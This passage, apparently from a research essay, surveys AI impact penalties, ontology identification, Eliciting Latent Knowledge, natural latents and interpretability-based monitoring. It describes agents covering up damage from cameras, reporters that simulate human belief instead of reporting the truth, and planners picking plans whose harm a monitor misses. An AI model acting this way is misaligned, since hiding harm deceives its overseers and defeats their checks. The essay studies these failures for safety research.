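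Other problems arise when an agent doesn't know what has already happened. Suppose it pays an invoice and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, it may pay twice, but if it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may get back money it never paid. If the tool is labeled unsafe to repeat, the agent knows that retrying is risky but still doesn't know whether the payment went through. The tool would have to provide a way to check, or treat a repeated request as the same payment.

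Some effects also continue outside the tools. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, the supplier may already have acted on it. Trofimov and Novikov list eight kinds of failure like these, and find that the standard labels can't fully express the information an agent would need to rule out any of them. A tool's publisher can describe refunds or temporary reservations in ordinary text, but designers then have to study each tool separately, which is much of the work that standard labels were supposed to save.

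### Scoring functions that people choose

Designers can also describe what they care about in general terms and let a model apply the description to each action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati use this idea to replace the learned values in AUP. People choose a set of scoring functions, q₁ to q_N, which can be anything that gives an action a number. The penalty for action a in state s is:

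Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is and λ is the weight on the penalty.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each action from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the actions on one concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so they used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline.

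Suppose the five scores for the baseline are 9, 9, 8, 8 and 9, and the scores for telling a useful lie are 8, 2, 6, 7 and 3. The differences add up to 17, so with λ at 0.5 the lie loses 8.5 points. The agent would tell the lie only if it rated the lie's usefulness more than 8.5 points above the baseline's.

The table gives results for the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. The violation rate includes only violations the agent could have avoided by choosing another action.

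| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target rate of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target rate of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target rate of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than it did without a penalty and earned about the same reward. When the target was 5%, its reward fell by roughly a quarter.

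The designers only had to name five concerns and write instructions for them, which is far less work than listing a billion variables. But Haiku determined what "honesty" meant in each scene, and separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations, so the results depend on those models' judgments. The penalty applies to any difference from the baseline, even when Haiku judges an action to be more honest than the baseline. An action that none of the five concerns covers can go unpenalized, as with any short list.

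### What learned variables cost

Letting an agent learn its own variables saves people from writing them, but it creates other work. First, the agent has to explore. In SafeLife, more than a fifth of the training came before the agent began to learn its task. Exploring was harmless in a video game, but a robot that acts at random in a real kitchen will break things. If it learns only from careful behavior, it may never see a broken vase and may not learn to represent one. A simulated kitchen avoids the damage, but somebody has to build it and decide which objects in it can break.

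Designers must also decide how many numbers the representation should contain, how many auxiliary goals to use and how heavily to weight the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* points out that the original AUP offers no principled way to choose the weight, and that it requires the agent to work out how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal. Scoring functions chosen by people don't require the agent to work this out.

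Checking what the variables mean may take the most human time. For a representation of 192 numbers, like the one in the maze experiment, a person might look at 200 pairs of scenes per number to see what changes in the scene when the number changes. At ten seconds per pair of scenes, this takes about 107 hours. But the condition of a vase may depend on two numbers together. Checking all 18,336 pairs of numbers in the same way takes about five working years, and larger combinations take far longer. Automated methods for reading learned variables could reduce this work, if people can trust the results.

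The easier methods that work for variables people choose don't work for learned variables until people know what those variables mean. For example, a user can tell a robot whether it may dirty the carpet, but not whether it may change learned variable 47. The robot could show the user pictures of the room before and after the change, but the user would judge only what is visible in them. If the designers retrain the model, variable 47 may represent something else, so they would have to repeat the check.

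## Translating between the agent's variables and ours

The ontology identification problem is the problem of matching what is in an agent's world model with things people have words for. Designers face it when they want to find out what a learned variable stands for. They also face it when they choose a variable themselves, such as "vase intact", because they have to find whatever tracks the vase in the agent's model. The match must still hold after the agent learns something new and its model changes.

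### Finding the diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains it with an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers who tried to write this goal into an AI could run into two problems, even though diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

The first problem is an unknown substrate, meaning the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, a proton consists of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered yet. The second is an unknown representation. Even programmers who know exactly what a diamond is may not know which part of the agent's model represents one.

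The representation problem is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that might be producing its sensory input. One of those programs could contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom. But the programmers understand only the program's output, which predicts what the agent's webcam will show. There is no general rule for calculating the number of diamonds from the inner workings of an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would fail, because it could have pictures placed in front of the webcam.

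To isolate the substrate problem, Arbital describes an agent with a model that people can read. All its hypotheses describe a world of classical atoms, and each carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent's goal is to make diamond, by maximizing the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. Later the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics. It can't form the hypothesis that atoms have parts, so its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world containing this computer, and nobody can predict what it will do in the real world.

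A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep counting them. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem. An agent would probably face it long before discovering new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Retraining a robot's encoder creates the same problem.

Rebinding can also require a value judgment. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Once the agent learns about neutrons, the old definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in the new model, where "programmer" may be as hard to locate as "diamond".

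A failed impact penalty would be harder to notice than a failed goal. If R is the change in the number of diamonds and the agent switches to a model without type-6 objects, R is zero for every plan. The agent can still plan for its task, but the penalty no longer restrains it.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its designers defined its goal. For example, an agent may aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that doesn't include atoms. Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that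 the agent might manipulate.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states, and the agent's possible actions and sensor readings must be the same in both. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

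The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Good maps let each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, apply the old rules and translate the result back:

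T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ

The two models should also agree about sensor readings, so A₁ should be close to A₀φ. The method scores each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It then searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch in both directions.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The search got stuck in several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

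| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth square matches the old right end, so the agent goes there, as a person would expect. An impact variable could use the same map. If the old penalty applied to moving an object from the left half of the corridor to the right half, moving it from square 2 to square 4 would still count as a full change, and moving it from square 2 to square 3 would count as half.

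De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't distinguish states that produce the same readings and respond to every action in the same way. Armstrong's two buckets, one with ordinary water and one with the late husband's bath water, might be two such states. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that need different solutions. The corridor belongs to the group in which the level of detail changes. A better map of the corridor wouldn't help with another group, in which the agent's physical or social surroundings change.

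### Where each choice needs a translation

An agent can calculate a penalty on human-specified variables only if they are translated into its own. It has to predict whether a plan will change "vase intact", but it makes its predictions in its own variables. When people have built the agent's model by hand, as Kovalenko and Redchych did for their office assistant, the two sets of variables are the same. When the model has learned to describe a scene with 192 numbers, somebody has to work out which combination of them corresponds to the vase.

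An agent can calculate a penalty on learned variables without any translation, which is much of their appeal. But people who can't read the variables don't know what the penalty protects.

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if it was trained only to choose actions. They also showed how to recover an approximation of this model from the agent's choices alone. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more capable and its goals involve more steps, while an agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no model. However, the proof starts from a set of states that the researcher and the agent can both observe, so it recovers the agent's predictions only about states that people can already identify. These predictions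 are useful for checking the agent's forecasts, but they don't show what its internal variables mean.

### Pinning a variable to a wire

Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of defining a stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire seems to avoid most of this, because the signal doesn't have to keep its meaning.

This works well for changes that would have happened without the AI. Suppose the exchange moves to a new building and somebody reuses the wire for a fire alarm. If that would have happened anyway, the wire carries alarm signals in both cases, so the comparison is still fair. The list now has a variable about fires instead of one about share prices.

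The AI still has to find the wire in its model. A wire is easier to locate than a stock exchange, because designers can give its position and voltage. But position and voltage are concepts too, and the agent with 192 learned numbers may have no variable for either. Designers know where to find the AI's sensor inputs, so they could use only wires that lead into the AI, but that list would be much shorter and would consist of the signals the AI can most easily control.

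There is also a difference between the signal and the thing people wanted to protect. Suppose the AI takes over the exchange and feeds the wire with invented prices that follow the same probabilities as the real ones would have. Every possible signal is then as likely with the AI as without it:

P(signal | X) = P(signal | ¬X)

The wire adds nothing to the penalty, even though the exchange no longer exists. Armstrong and Levinstein would answer that the AI can't do this to a billion varied signals without disturbing some of them. That may be true of an AI with ordinary abilities, but the protection then comes from the number of wires, and each wire protects only its own signal. To protect the exchange itself, designers have to be able to find it in the AI's model.

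### Predict, translate, score

One design would combine the strengths of the two choices. The agent would use its own variables for predictions, because people can't write down a model that is as good, and people would choose the variables for the score. A translator would connect them. The penalty for a plan takes three steps:

1. The agent predicts the state that would follow from the plan, ẑ(a), and the state that would follow from doing nothing, ẑ(∅).
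2. The translator h converts both predictions into variables that people understand, such as "vase intact: no".
3. A formula that people have chosen compares the two translations.

R(a) = D( h(ẑ(a)), h(ẑ(∅)) )

D could be, for instance, total variation distance or a weighted count of the changes. If the translator can answer questions in ordinary language, people don't have to finish their list in advance. When a plan looks unusual, they can ask whether it would move anybody's credit card.

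This design also limits the damage when the agent's model changes, because designers would have to replace h but could keep the list and the formula. If the penalty used only learned variables, a new model would change what the penalty measures, possibly without anyone noticing.

The design can't recover information that the agent's model has lost. In the maze experiment, the world model had almost no trace of the block's position, so no translator could have reported it reliably. Everything else depends on h, which designers would have to train.

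### What the translator learns

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training the translator is hard. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes in a camera's video and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted videos people like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, although the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly.

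Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter is the translator h. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it also answers correctly in situations they can't follow.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own variables. If those variables record what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and converts them into a phrase such as "inside the vault". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. They differ only when the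 video is misleading.

Labeling mistakes make this worse. Suppose the people who label the training data get 50 of 10,000 questions wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favors the human simulator.

With a human simulator, the penalty R measures how much a plan changes what people would believe, so the agent can lower it by hiding damage. Suppose a robot has three plans for crossing a room, and the penalty for breaking a vase is 5. The robot can hide the damage by putting a photograph of the intact vase in front of the camera, which lowers its reward by 1 point.

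| Plan | Task reward | Total with the direct translator | Total with the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Break the vase and leave the pieces | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Break the vase and cover it up | 9 | 4 | 9 |

With the direct translator, the robot goes round the vase, but with the human simulator it breaks the vase and hides the damage. Without a penalty, the robot would also have broken the vase, but left the pieces where people could find them.

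More cameras would make a cover-up harder. Christiano and colleagues think careful designers should install them but not rely on them, because a capable enough system could fool many sensors, and people would have to keep adding sensors to defend themselves against their own AI. They also consider ways to make training favor the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, but argue that the ones they examined are not enough.

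The report doesn't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The combined design faces this difficulty even if human simulators are rare, because people would need some way to tell which reporter they had.

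### Can easy cases settle the hard ones?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could find the right translation. Suppose a method could use people's answers to a limited number of easy cases to produce a translator that never reports that the diamond is safe when it isn't, and that always settles some cases people hadn't answered. Designers could add the new answers to the old ones and run the method again, settling more cases each round. A small set of easy examples would then determine what "safe" means in situations that nobody had thought about.

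In some of these situations, people may have no settled view. If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, is it still the same diamond, and was it safe in the meantime? The easy examples don't settle this, so no method can learn the answer from them. The same argument applies to a concept such as "nobody comes to harm". To learn that concept, a method would have to derive a large part of human ethics from a few uncontroversial cases, which the critics find implausible.

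The main reply is that a translator doesn't have to answer every question. It could recognize the easy cases, settle some hard ones that have a clear answer, and report the rest as ambiguous. A planner could then choose only plans for which the answer is a clear yes. People who don't want anyone to burn in a volcano can choose a future in which this clearly doesn't happen, without deciding for every possible arrangement of molecules whether it is a person.

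Critics respond that a safety guarantee still assumes there is a fact about which cases are clear, and a finite set of examples doesn't determine where the clear cases end either. This weakens the guarantee, but the reply remains useful for an impact penalty, which can count every ambiguous outcome as a change. The robot would then leave the diamond in one piece. As with a whitelist, the agent would be less useful, because the penalty would also rule out good plans whose results are unlike anything people have judged.

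### Concepts that any model would share

Translation would be much easier if agents and people formed the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to signs that this often happens. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so the child must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and different networks arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when such agreement is guaranteed.

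They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with hidden variables of their own, called latents. A latent Λ can have two important properties:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

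A natural latent can be learned from either of two parts of a system, and once it is known, neither part gives any more information about the other. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so a detailed description of either one reveals it. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one portion gives no information about the motion in the other.

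Their first theorem is that any latent with the mediation property determines any latent with the redundancy property. The mediating latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain whatever they have in common. A redundant latent can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of what they have in common.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the two batches. The median result, heads or tails, is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same median. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the two medians differ only about 2% of the time. The bias therefore almost determines the median, as the theorem implies.

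In the second theorem, Alice's latent and Bob's are both assumed to mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient by the first theorem. It is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy property.

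Let X₁ be a photograph of the room from the door and X₂ one from the window. Each photograph shows whether the vase is intact. If the robot's internal variables account for everything the two photographs have in common, then "vase intact" is a function of those variables, however strange they are. Designers would then know that this function exists, even if they had not yet found it.

Each condition of the theorem excludes some cases that matter for impact measures:

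- The robot's variables have to mediate. The world model in the maze experiment had almost lost the block, so its variables did not account for everything that two views of the maze would share.
- Both sides have to make the same predictions about the observations, although they can disagree about other things. An AI that foresees consequences people don't expect may break this condition in just the situations where people most need a translation.
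- The evidence has to appear in both places. A credit card under a fridge may be visible in neither photograph, and a good fake looks like a diamond in both.

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either observation, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. Two thermometers in the same room don't meet this condition if each reading is off by a random amount. The room's temperature explains why their readings rise and fall together, but it can't be calculated exactly from either one. Approximate natural latents are more common, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting examples to be approximate.

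The theorems show that a translation exists but don't give a method for finding it. They also don't connect natural latents with what people care about. The average temperature of the room may be a better natural latent than the condition of one small vase, and the difference between the two buckets of water is unlikely to be a natural latent.

### Reading today's models

The best evidence about translation in practice comes from language models, because researchers have spent years trying to read their internal activity. Many of these researchers now have less ambitious goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. Researchers have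 found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are making progress in turning its internal activity into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. At each point in a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe the activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. This is an autoencoder like the one in SafeLife, but with a paragraph of English in place of the single number. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes, so they judge it by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the numbers.

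This training doesn't reward the system for agreeing with human answers, so it avoids the pressure towards a human simulator that comes from labeled questions. It still involves some human interpretation, because training from scratch was unstable and produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught the system with summaries of the text the model was reading. A summary describes what a reader would see in the text, which may differ from what the model inferred. Training on the summaries alone let the second copy account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

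The descriptions have been useful for finding faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also have some connection with what the model does next. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

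The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, a description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighboring points in the text are more likely to be true. But an impact penalty often depends on the kind of detail that these descriptions get wrong, such as which vase broke or whose account an agent emptied. The descriptions also miss 20% to 40% of the variation, and they could leave out a trace as faint as the block's in the maze experiment with almost no loss of accuracy.

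In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata finds that individual parts of language models are easier to understand than most people had thought. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, but calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. If it is right, many learned variables already match human concepts, which supports the hope behind natural latents.

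A variable that people can read can still be inaccurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a tool for reading the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

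People could also ask the agent what its plan would change, or read the reasoning it writes down. Lindsey explains that Anthropic is reluctant to depend on this because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the relevant information is available only in its activations. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

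These tools would have to work better in a penalty than in a monitor. If a monitor misreads one event in a hundred at random, people still learn about most of the others. But a planning agent compares many plans and picks one with a low penalty, so it tends to select plans whose harm the translator misses. Nearly all this evidence also comes from language models. The world models that robots use to predict physical events are less well studied, and no comparable results show that people can tell when such a model predicts a broken vase.

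### When to trust a match

Suppose designers find a learned variable that has been high whenever the vase was whole and low whenever it was broken. They need more than this record before relying on it, because a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background also predicts well until the background changes. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, Freeborn (2026) calls a learned variable certified when there is good reason to believe that its relationship with what it predicts would survive every change that ought to make no difference. Researchers have to specify those changes independently, because any variable would pass a test limited to the cases in which it happened to work.

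Freeborn compares two variables from physics. The first comes from a neural network trained on a simple model of a magnet, a grid of tiny spins that point up or down. The network learned to summarize each block of spins by the direction of the majority. Physicists have a theory of which microscopic details stop mattering at large scales in such a magnet, so they know under which changes the summary should still work. The learned summary also gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for a quantity whose exact value is 1, and Freeborn considers this variable certified.

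The second variable, called softness, predicts which particles in a glass-forming liquid are about to move. In simulations, about 90% of the particles that were about to move had positive softness. Anyone can calculate softness from a simple formula, but nobody knows what physical property it measures, and no theory establishes under which changes it should remain valid. Freeborn concludes that softness can't yet be certified, which leaves open whether it is a real physical variable or only happens to correlate with movement.

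Most variables in an impact measure are like softness. Designers can test a "vase" variable under different lighting, from different angles and with vases of different colors, and each test it passes should make them more confident in it. But no theory lists all the changes in a kitchen that shouldn't matter. Whether a change matters also depends on what people care about, as with the two buckets of water.
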